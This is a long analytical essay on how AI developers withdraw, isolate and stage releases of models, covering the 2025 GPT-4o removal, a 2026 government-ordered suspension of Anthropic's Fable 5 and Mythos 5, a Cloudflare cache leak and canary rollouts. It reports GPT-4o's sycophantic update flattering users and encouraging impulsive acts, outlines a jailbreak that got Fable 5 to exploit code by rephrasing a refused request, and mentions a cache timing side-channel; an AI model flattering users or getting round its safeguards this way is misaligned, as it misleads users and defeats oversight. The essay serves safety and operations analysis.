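David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

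Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could still have changed the car's design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The prompts, agents and approvals that organisations build around an AI model entrench it in the same way, on a smaller scale.

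A developer can stop serving a hosted model almost at once, whereas nobody can recall every car in an afternoon. But the consequences of stopping become harder to bear over time.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's argument against later experience, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival grow up around it and obstruct control. It also discusses work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where political pressure leads people to read uncertain evidence optimistically and so to overfish. Dependence on an AI model raises the probability of danger needed to justify suspending it, and may similarly tempt decision-makers to underestimate how likely the danger is.

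Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict a new technology's harms, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some of his proposals. A society can keep several technical options available so that it doesn't rely on one. It can build many small units instead of a few very large ones. When it cannot tell how expensive a correction will be, it can choose the option with the lowest fixed costs, so that it loses less money if the choice was wrong. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", which is close to C in the formula above.

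Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, but his theory, Croy objects, gives no way to decide how much of it to buy. Mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and knowing whether guarding against them is worth the money requires some ability to predict them, which Collingridge ruled out.

The threshold model also requires someone to guess how often warnings will arrive. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being right, and the expected loss from leaving the model running is $500 million. If suspension costs $1 billion, it isn't worthwhile. If preparation has cut that cost to $100 million, suspension is worthwhile and the loss falls to $100 million. The preparation has saved $400 million, which works out to $40 million a year if such a warning arrives once in ten years on average, or $4 million a year if it arrives once in a century. Croy's more modest conclusion is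 that at least some of the options a society develops should be easy to correct, which seems sensible when the guesses are this poor.

Collingridge may also have been too pessimistic about late control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Civil aviation became very safe because the industry built precautions into its equipment, procedures and training. Competent organisations and highly standardised designs helped. Hosted AI is similarly concentrated in a few companies. But AI also resembles the technologies that the article describes as hardest to manage, whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined. Late control also works only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable and reversible. That was roughly true of car exhaust, but might not be of a model that helps someone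 make a weapon.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users reacted strongly in August 2025 when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. Each account lost the older models when it received GPT-5, which launched on August 7. Willison (2025) recorded at the time, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that there was no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, and programmers could still use the older models through the API.

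One of OpenAI's aims in removing its older models was to spare users from choosing among a confusing list. The company does not seem to have expected much trouble. It mentioned the removal only in passing at the GPT-5 launch event, where an employee had the new model write a "eulogy" for the outgoing ones, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*.

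Users complained immediately, some of them saying that GPT-5 had broken their workflows, Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* reported. Others had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play or emotional support and found the new model a poor substitute. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by August 12 it was again available by default to everyone who paid, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

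Altman conceded that suddenly removing models that people depended on in their workflows "was a mistake" (post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that he was surprised by how attached people were to GPT-4o (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Yet Altman said in a longer text of his post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces, that OpenAI had been tracking this kind of attachment for about a year, so even a developer that is looking for dependence can badly underestimate it.

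OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the date on January 29 (OpenAI, 2026). Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", given that the company promises API customers at least six months for generally available models. OpenAI said it had earlier restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. It said that it had since added warmth and more control over tone to newer models, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

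If ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, a tenth of a percent of them was at least a few hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions of the model before the shutdown. OpenAI went ahead this time but again left the API alone, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that programmers kept access after the February date.

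Dependence delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months, and OpenAI completed it once most users had moved and the company had less to lose by removing it. The threshold model would predict this. But the August removal was a product decision, and OpenAI gave up little by reversing it. It might have kept GPT-4o offline if it had believed the model was dangerous.

In a post the week before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model anyway, and did not mention this weakness when it later explained why. Some of the people most upset by the removal may have been the ones the weakness affected most. If so, their attachment made the model both riskier and harder to withdraw.

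### Has dependence kept a dangerous model running?

There is good evidence that withdrawing a model is disruptive, and some evidence that the disruption delays ordinary retirements. There is no public case in which a developer clearly believed that a model was dangerous and kept it running because too many people relied on it.

The most direct statement from inside an AI company is about an ordinary retirement. In April 2025, OpenAI's Ted Sanders explained why the company was not yet retiring o3-mini, even though it expected a newer model to be much better. He said OpenAI didn't want to remove a model prematurely while developers still found value in it, and that retirement might make sense once most of them had happily switched (Willison (2025)). Dependence clearly influenced that decision, but keeping o3-mini longer posed no obvious danger.

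Developers have also acted quickly on heavily used products. In April 2025, when ChatGPT was already very popular, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. But users got the previous version back, so they lost little. The case is therefore better evidence that developers will act when a rollback causes little disruption than that they will when it causes a lot.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks like a stronger counterexample, because Anthropic complied the same day it received the US order, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, 2026. But a legal order changes the calculation because defying it brings penalties. If the penalty exceeded $500 million, the developer in the example above would comply even if it thought there was no danger. Few products can have depended on the models, which were only three days old, as Galactica had been. Customers could also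 still use Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic used the size of its audience as an argument against the order to suspend access to Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, so it might well have objected with far fewer users. Still, one would expect dependence to enter such a dispute in this way, as a reason to demand stronger evidence.

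The US government treated two withdrawals in 2026 very differently. It ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 immediately, an order that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. When the Pentagon had to stop using Claude, it allowed itself six months, took seven, and used the model in a war in the meantime. This fits the idea that a government hesitates more when a withdrawal disrupts its own work. But the first case concerned an alleged security risk in brand-new models and the second a contract dispute over an established one, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from dependence. The Pentagon case does show that dependence can slow a withdrawal after it has been decided.

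Outsiders usually never hear about a suspension that a developer considered but rejected as too disruptive, whereas completed withdrawals are announced and draw complaints from customers. Counting known withdrawals therefore makes developers look more willing to act than they are. When a developer adds a filter instead of suspending a model, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the filter was the best remedy or the developer chose it to avoid the disruption of a suspension.

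## Cutting off one product, customer group or region at a time

If disruption makes people hesitate to withdraw a model, one remedy is to disrupt fewer customers at once. Developers can do this through isolation, which means dividing a deployment into parts so that they can withdraw a model from one part while the rest keep working. The parts may be products, groups of customers, cloud hosts or countries. For example, a developer with a fault in its coding tool could withdraw the model from that tool and leave its chatbot running.

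### Setting up the boundaries

A developer has to build these boundaries before it needs them. It starts by giving each product its own endpoint (the network address that receives its requests) and its own credential (a secret key that identifies the sender). The developer can then refuse one product's requests while accepting another's. If a chatbot and a coding tool share a key, revoking it stops both. Selling a model through several hosts also creates some of this separation. AI API Radar's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists five platforms that offered Fable 5 on its release day, some under different model names.

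Each product also needs a version setting that records which model it uses. The developer keeps this setting outside the product's code, so an engineer can move one product to another model by changing one entry in a table.

Separate serving pools (groups of machines that run a model) keep a technical fault from spreading. On March 20, 2025, faulty code was active in only one of OpenAI's clusters. According to OpenAI (2025), an average of 70% of requests to that cluster failed for about half an hour, while the global error rate was about 8% and customers on other clusters noticed nothing. If nearly all the errors came from that cluster, it was handling about a ninth of the traffic. OpenAI's engineers moved the traffic to other clusters, which must have had spare capacity.

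Access rules determine who may use a model. A rule can apply to a customer's account, a country, or a risk class that the developer assigns, such as "verified hospital" or "new and unverified". Applying these rules correctly depends on accurate information about users. A developer knows its account holders fairly well and can guess a user's country from the internet connection, but it usually knows nothing about the individuals who use a business customer's product.

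### Withdrawing a model from one of three products

Suppose a developer runs model B behind a chatbot, a coding tool and an API. Its engineers discover that B sometimes deletes the wrong files when the coding tool lets it run commands. The chatbot has no such tool, so the fault can do no damage there. The developer decides to return the coding tool to the previous model, A, as follows:

1. An engineer loads A onto enough machines to handle the coding tool's traffic.
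2. The engineer changes the coding tool's version setting from B to A and leaves the other two settings alone. New tasks now start on A.
3. The developer stops the tasks that B has already begun. With a milder fault it might let B finish them, because changing models halfway through a task can cause errors of its own.
4. The engineer blocks the coding tool's credential from reaching B, in case an old copy of the software ignores the new setting.
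5. The team searches the logs for requests to B that still carry that credential.

Chatbot users notice nothing. The API is harder to handle because some customers have built their own coding tools that also let B run commands. The developer can warn these customers or refuse requests that give B such a tool, but it cannot change the model name in their code.

Application makers can separate their products in the same way. GitHub offers models from several developers in its Copilot coding assistant. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced on June 5 that the company had withdrawn GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot but kept it for code review. GitHub (2026) also announced that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 on September 1, except for individual subscribers on annual plans. Both were planned retirements, and GitHub did not describe the models as dangerous, but they are good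 evidence that a company can withdraw a model by product and by customer group when it has the settings in place.

### Shared parts that defeat isolation

Products that look separate often depend on the same components. The weights are the most important, because a fault in them affects every product that uses the model. A fault in a system prompt can also spread if the developer builds the prompts for several products from one template. Anthropic's faulty instruction in April 2026 was limited to Claude Code only because it was part of that tool's own prompt.

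A shared safety classifier that starts blocking harmless requests does so in every product that uses it. Attackers who learn to get past it can do so in all of those products. Similarly, when a shared login system fails, people cannot get into any of the products that use it, no matter how many serving pools there are.

Spare capacity is easy to overlook. If engineers move the coding tool in the example to machines that the chatbot also uses, the extra traffic may slow both products or bring them down, even if the original fault was confined to the coding tool.

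Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 gives some idea of how much separate hosting helps. At its worst, the error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports a peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, partly because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same place. All these customers used the same weights, so the difference must have come from the systems around them.

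### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. The less restricted Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

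The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whose description is relayed in Forrester's *Total Recall*, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the rest of the method took several manual steps. The model identified software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later wrote that the model also produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

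The government had some reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Officials had just learned of one way past the safeguards and could not rule out a worse one. The models were also only three days old, so suspending them would disrupt customers about as little as it ever would. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order because a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

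Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new in this demonstration either, because every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, the suspension averted almost no harm from this jailbreak. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

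The published evidence strongly supports Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The argument doesn't fully address the concern that other jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours looking for them, and nobody had found one that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Restricting access by nationality was an odd choice, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The choice makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, but a competent service could presumably get an American's login. It is also unclear why the order included Mythos 5, whose approved users could reach its abilities without a jailbreak.

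### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The government had ordered a partial suspension, but it became global because Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately.

The order covered a French engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris, so blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough. Asking account holders would not have been enough either, because they are not always the people using Claude. When an insurer's staff use a claims assistant built on Claude, Anthropic knows the insurer, or perhaps only the software company that built the assistant, but not the staff members using it.

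Even a good check would have let many people through. If 50 million users were foreign nationals (an invented figure) and the check wrongly cleared one in a hundred, half a million people would have kept access that the order prohibited. A developer can accept that error rate when it only wants to reduce misuse, but not when the law allows no exceptions.

Forrester argues that Anthropic could have avoided the global cut-off if it had been able to bar non-US citizens and prove that its customers could too, but adds that this is much harder than it sounds, particularly for companies that host or resell the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

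The boundaries that did exist worked well. Anthropic suspended two models and kept all its others running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of those that remained. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot and kept the other Claude models available.

Anthropic also restored access in parts. On June 26, the government let it return Mythos 5 to some US organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Access is much easier to approve for a short list of known organisations than for the general public, which may be why the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

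The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, with a new classifier to block the reported technique. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to restore access for its other partners.

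Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out. Once the government dropped the restriction, the company no longer needed to keep them out. Unless it built a nationality check anyway, another order like the first would probably lead to another global cut-off.

### How much disruption the suspension caused

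Nobody seems to have published a figure for the total disruption, but a few companies described what happened to their own customers. GitLab hosts software projects and sells an AI assistant for programmers. Everyone who tried to use Fable 5 in the assistant's chat on GitLab.com received an error. GitLab's *2026-06-13: Duo - Claude Fable is not working* (2026) records that the errors continued until engineers removed the model from the product. Users could switch to another model, but only by hand.

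Forrester thinks the suspension probably did little harm to large companies. Many had been testing the models internally, but most had not yet built them into products. Individual subscribers could also use Fable 5, though it used up their allowance quickly. Forrester's view of the harm is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is convincing because the models were only three days old. Forrester warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, when customers have built more around it.

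The suspension also damaged confidence in the supplier. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that it had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese competitors such as Zhipu. Forrester suggests that US companies keep a foreign model as a backup but advises against switching to one in response, because foreign suppliers are also subject to governments and export controls.

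A smaller fault a month later affected customers in much the same way. On July 16, an average of 1.4% of requests to Fable 5 in Copilot failed over four and a half hours, with a peak of about 31%, because of a problem at the company that supplied the model. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) states that other models in Copilot had no significant problems and that users could avoid the errors by switching. In both cases, having several models in one product limited the disruption for users who knew to switch.

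### Cloudflare's withdrawal of GLM-5.3

A cloud host can withdraw a model from its own service while other hosts keep offering it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, did this in September 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), after some customers received text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration error that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model.

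The leak came from a shared memory called the KV cache. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores them in this cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every word of its answer. Cloudflare used one group of machines to read the prompt and fill the cache, and a second group to write the answer. The machines wrote new data over the old instead of erasing the cache between requests, which is common practice because it is faster.

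Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the first group of machines had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the mismatch before launch and expected SGLang to reject prompts that were too long. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that SGLang instead marked the prompt as rejected, replaced it with a one-token placeholder and processed it anyway. The first group of machines filled a single page of memory, but the second group read all the pages set aside for the long prompt, most of which still contained other people's data. The customer received a fluent answer and no error message. Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked for errors and speed, but not the content of the answers.

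Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak late on September 8. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, and made the model private at 14:00 UTC. It corrected the configuration, patched SGLang and reopened the model at 19:40. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) takes these times from Cloudflare's report. In that report, Cloudflare counted 155 leaked responses since August 27 and found no other model affected.

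Cloudflare could have blocked only very long prompts. Every leaked response answered a prompt longer than 681,280 tokens, so a length limit would have stopped this leak and kept the model available to almost everyone else. But the company may not have known that at 14:00, and customers lost the model for less than six hours. Taking the whole model offline seems the right choice when private data is leaking and the cause is uncertain.

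Customers could have run GLM-5.3 elsewhere in the meantime, because its weights are open. Two days before the withdrawal, vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) had explained how to run the model with prompts of up to a million tokens on vLLM, a rival to SGLang. How many customers switched is unknown. They had little reason to think switching was urgent, since Cloudflare's status page mentioned only "increased errors" and the company did not disclose the leak until October 26.

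Changing hosts would not necessarily have helped either, because any host that ran SGLang with the same division between two groups of machines might have had the same bug. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6 because it produced gibberish, but did not realise that it could leak data. The SGLang team released its fixes in October, so other hosts may have stayed vulnerable for weeks after Cloudflare had protected its own customers. Isolation by host works well when one host makes a mistake, but much less well when the mistake is in software that many hosts share.

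### Blocking a model in one country

Governments can also cut off a service within their borders. In South Korea, the Chinese company DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot app from app stores on February 15, 2025, at the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator, which was concerned about how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek made the app available again on April 28.

The block on DeepSeek's app affected only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked, so the regulator advised users not to enter personal information. This kept the disruption small but left existing users exposed to the risk that had prompted the block. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a company in China without users' consent.

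On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. A regulator can do little directly against such a company and has to rely on app stores and internet providers in its jurisdiction.

Neither country could remove the copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people were running themselves. These copies hardly matter for privacy, because a copy on a Korean server need not send anything to China, so a country-level block can be adequate for that risk. The same block can be nearly useless if the danger is in the model's answers, because people can still get those answers from their own copies.

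### What isolation costs

Separate serving pools need more machines than a shared one. Suppose three products each use 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To cover demand up to three standard deviations above average, a developer needs 160 machines per product, or 480 in all. If the products share one pool and their demand varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √3, or about 35, and 404 machines are enough. Separate pools therefore need about 19% more machines. The difference disappears if all three products are always busiest at the same time, because none of them then has spare machines for the others to use.

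Sharing memory also saves money. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes fitting more requests onto each machine, which lets the company serve more customers at lower cost but requires it to protect the cache they share. Some systems also reuse one customer's cached results when another customer sends the same text. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), reused results come back faster, so an attacker can guess at other people's prompts and measure which guesses get a quick answer. Separating customers' caches completely would be simpler but slower. The paper proposes SafeKV, which stops customers from sharing sensitive entries and keeps most of the gain in speed.

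Every boundary also creates more combinations to test. If three products can each run either of two models, the developer has six pairings to check instead of three, and two versions of a safety classifier would make that twelve combinations. Engineers will be tempted to skip the pairings that nobody currently uses, including the old model in the new version of the product, which they would need in an emergency.

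Identity checks mainly burden users. To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship from its users, and application makers would have had to do the same for theirs. Both would have created large stores of sensitive documents for an event that might never happen. People entitled to access would have lost it if they lacked the right papers. Anthropic had already reduced the privacy of Fable 5 customers by keeping their data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, and it conceded that this had hurt its relations with them.

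For most products, rules based on accounts and products are probably a better use of effort than rules based on nationality. The developer needs the accounts for billing anyway, and these rules help with many kinds of fault. A nationality check would have been very valuable in June 2026 but is of little use against a coding tool that deletes files.

### When the flaw is in the weights

Cutting off one part of a deployment is enough when the danger depends on something only that part has. In the example above, model B could delete files only where it had a tool for running commands. Cloudflare's leak depended on Cloudflare's configuration. If the danger requires only sending the model text and reading its answer, it exists in every product, and withdrawing the model from one may only send attackers to another.

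The formula from the previous section can be extended to include this movement. Suppose again that suspending a model everywhere costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. Withdrawing it from the coding tool alone costs $200 million, but some of the harm then moves to the chatbot and the API (all figures are invented):

| Action | Cost | Harm that moves | Harm averted | Threshold |
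|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everywhere | $1 billion | None | $10 billion | 10% |
| Coding tool only | $200 million | None | $10 billion | 2% |
| Coding tool only | $200 million | 50% | $5 billion | 4% |
| Coding tool only | $200 million | 90% | $1 billion | 20% |

If none of the harm moves elsewhere, the narrow withdrawal is always better than suspending the model everywhere, because it averts the same harm with a fifth of the disruption. If half the harm moves, the narrow withdrawal is worthwhile once the danger is at least 4% likely to be real, but above 16% it is better to suspend the model everywhere. If 90% moves, full suspension is better at any probability high enough to justify the narrow withdrawal. A high percentage is realistic for deliberate misuse, because determined attackers can open an account with another product in minutes. For accidents it should be close to zero, since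 nobody is trying to make them happen.

In the first hours, the developer may not know whether a fault lies in the model's weights or in one product. It can withdraw the model only from the product where the fault appeared and risk missing the fault elsewhere, or suspend the model everywhere and restore each product once engineers have checked it. The second option is safer, and good isolation makes it less disruptive because products that pass the check can come back without waiting for the rest.

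## Releasing updates in stages so that they can be reversed early

In a staged rollout, a developer first sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share only if checks pass. If a fault appears early, most users are still on the old version. Reversing the update then disrupts few people, so even a weak warning can justify it.

### From offline tests to full release

Suppose a developer wants to replace model A with model B in a customer support assistant. A reasonable plan might look like this, though the shares and responsibilities differ between companies:

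| Stage | What the team measures | Who can stop it | What triggers a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Scores on fixed questions and past failures | Automatic gate, release manager | Failure of a mandatory test |
| Shadow running | Differences from A on real requests | Evaluation team | More serious errors than A |
| 1% of live traffic | Error rates, complaints, handovers to human staff | Automatic switch, engineer on duty | A metric crosses an agreed limit |
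| 10%, then 50% | The same, for each language and type of customer | Engineer on duty, safety lead | One group crosses the limit |
| Full release | The same, plus slow signals such as repeat complaints | Engineer on duty, safety lead | The same, or a credible outside report |

Offline tests use stored questions, so nobody outside the company sees B's answers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a growing collection of past failures, such as privacy leaks and misuse of tools, and replaying it against each new version. In an example rule from *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), a version that passes every check goes forward, one that passes at least 60% goes to human reviewers, and anything lower is blocked. A version that leaks private data but passes everything else would go to review instead of being blocked, so the reviewers have to know which failures matter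 most.

In shadow running, the new version (B) receives copies of real requests, but users see only the current version's (A's) answers. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this with updates to simulated robots in *Governed Capability Evolution*. Of the faults they detected before activation, isolated tests found 60% and shadow running found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which a robot kept retrying a movement. Shadow running is more limited with a chatbot because users reply to A's answers, not B's. With an agent, the developer also has to stop B's tools from changing anything, since B could otherwise repeat actions A has already taken, such as emailing a customer.

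Engineers often call a release to a small share of live traffic a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic while the team watches measures such as the error rate and how often the agent hands a conversation to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours, even if only a prompt has changed.

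*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises teams to decide before a trial what will stop it and who may stop it. The engineer on duty should probably be able to do so without asking anyone, because a false alarm does little harm while the new version's share is small. The paper also recommends leaving the new version unchanged during the trial. If engineers adjust it halfway through, the adjusted version normally counts as a new candidate, since the earlier results came from a different version.

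*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant whose operators extended updates to more users by region and language. This makes a fault easy to contain, but a fault that occurs only in Thai will stay hidden until Thai users get the update. Releasing the update to a random sample of all users would reveal the fault sooner.

Application makers can go through the same stages when they move from one snapshot to another. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) address the harder case of a provider changing a hosted model without changing its version name. They suggest that application makers write down how the model must behave, test it by category of risk, and block updates that fall short. But application makers can block an update only if the provider still serves the old version; otherwise, the tests can only warn them of a problem.

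### How much traffic it takes to see a fault

Let r be the share of interactions in which a failure occurs, and n the number of interactions in the trial. If the interactions are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 interactions has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 interactions. More generally, if a failure occurs at a rate of r per interaction, it takes about 3/r interactions to reach that chance.

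If the assistant handles a million interactions a day, an update released to 1% of traffic takes three days to reach 30,000 interactions, while a full release takes 43 minutes. Engineers therefore find the fault much later in a staged rollout, but fewer failures occur while they respond to it. Suppose they need six hours to confirm the fault and reverse the update. After a full release, users have another 250,000 interactions in that time, with about 25 more failures. At a 1% share, they have 2,500 interactions, most likely with no further failures.

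The formula gives the chance that a failure occurs, not that anyone recognises it. If monitoring detects only one failure in ten, the chance of catching at least one during 30,000 interactions drops to 26%, and the trial needs 300,000 interactions to get back to 95%.

Comparing two versions is even harder. If version A fails once in 10,000 interactions and version B fails twice, then in 30,000 interactions each, A will fail three times on average and B six times. But A would fail six or more times by chance about 8% of the time, so a developer could easily mistake a real doubling of the failure rate for bad luck.

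Interactions with a deployed model aren't independent of one another. For example, Anthropic's 2025 routing error tended to affect the same users repeatedly. Because such failures are concentrated among a few people, 30,000 interactions from 1,000 users provide less information than 30,000 interactions each from a different user.

### Faults that more traffic does not reveal

Some harms take time to develop. If users take two months to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a three-day trial won't include any cases, even with a million participants. A developer could keep a random group on the old version for several months and compare them with users of the new version, but most people would be using the new version during that time.

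Other harms don't show up in any metric. Someone who gets wrong but convincing medical advice may rate the answer highly and never find out it was wrong. The share of failures that monitoring detects is then zero, so the chance of detecting the problem is also zero for any n.

A fault may also appear only under rare conditions. Cloudflare's leak in 2026 required an extremely long prompt. A bug in Claude Code had a more ordinary trigger, a session left idle for over an hour. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the tool to clear Claude's old reasoning from such sessions. Because of the bug, it then kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

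Anthropic wrote that the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

Testers have to search for triggers like these, for example by trying very long prompts and stale sessions. That is much harder if someone planted the trigger, since ordinary traffic may never contain a secret phrase.

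### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. After an update that OpenAI released in April 2025, GPT-4o praised people too much and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run offline evaluations and safety tests on the update, asked experts to talk to the model, and carried out an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed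 the risk for some time.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these few people's impressions. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this decision the biggest mistake.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on user approval. A larger test would presumably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because sycophancy was raising the score. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and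 not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

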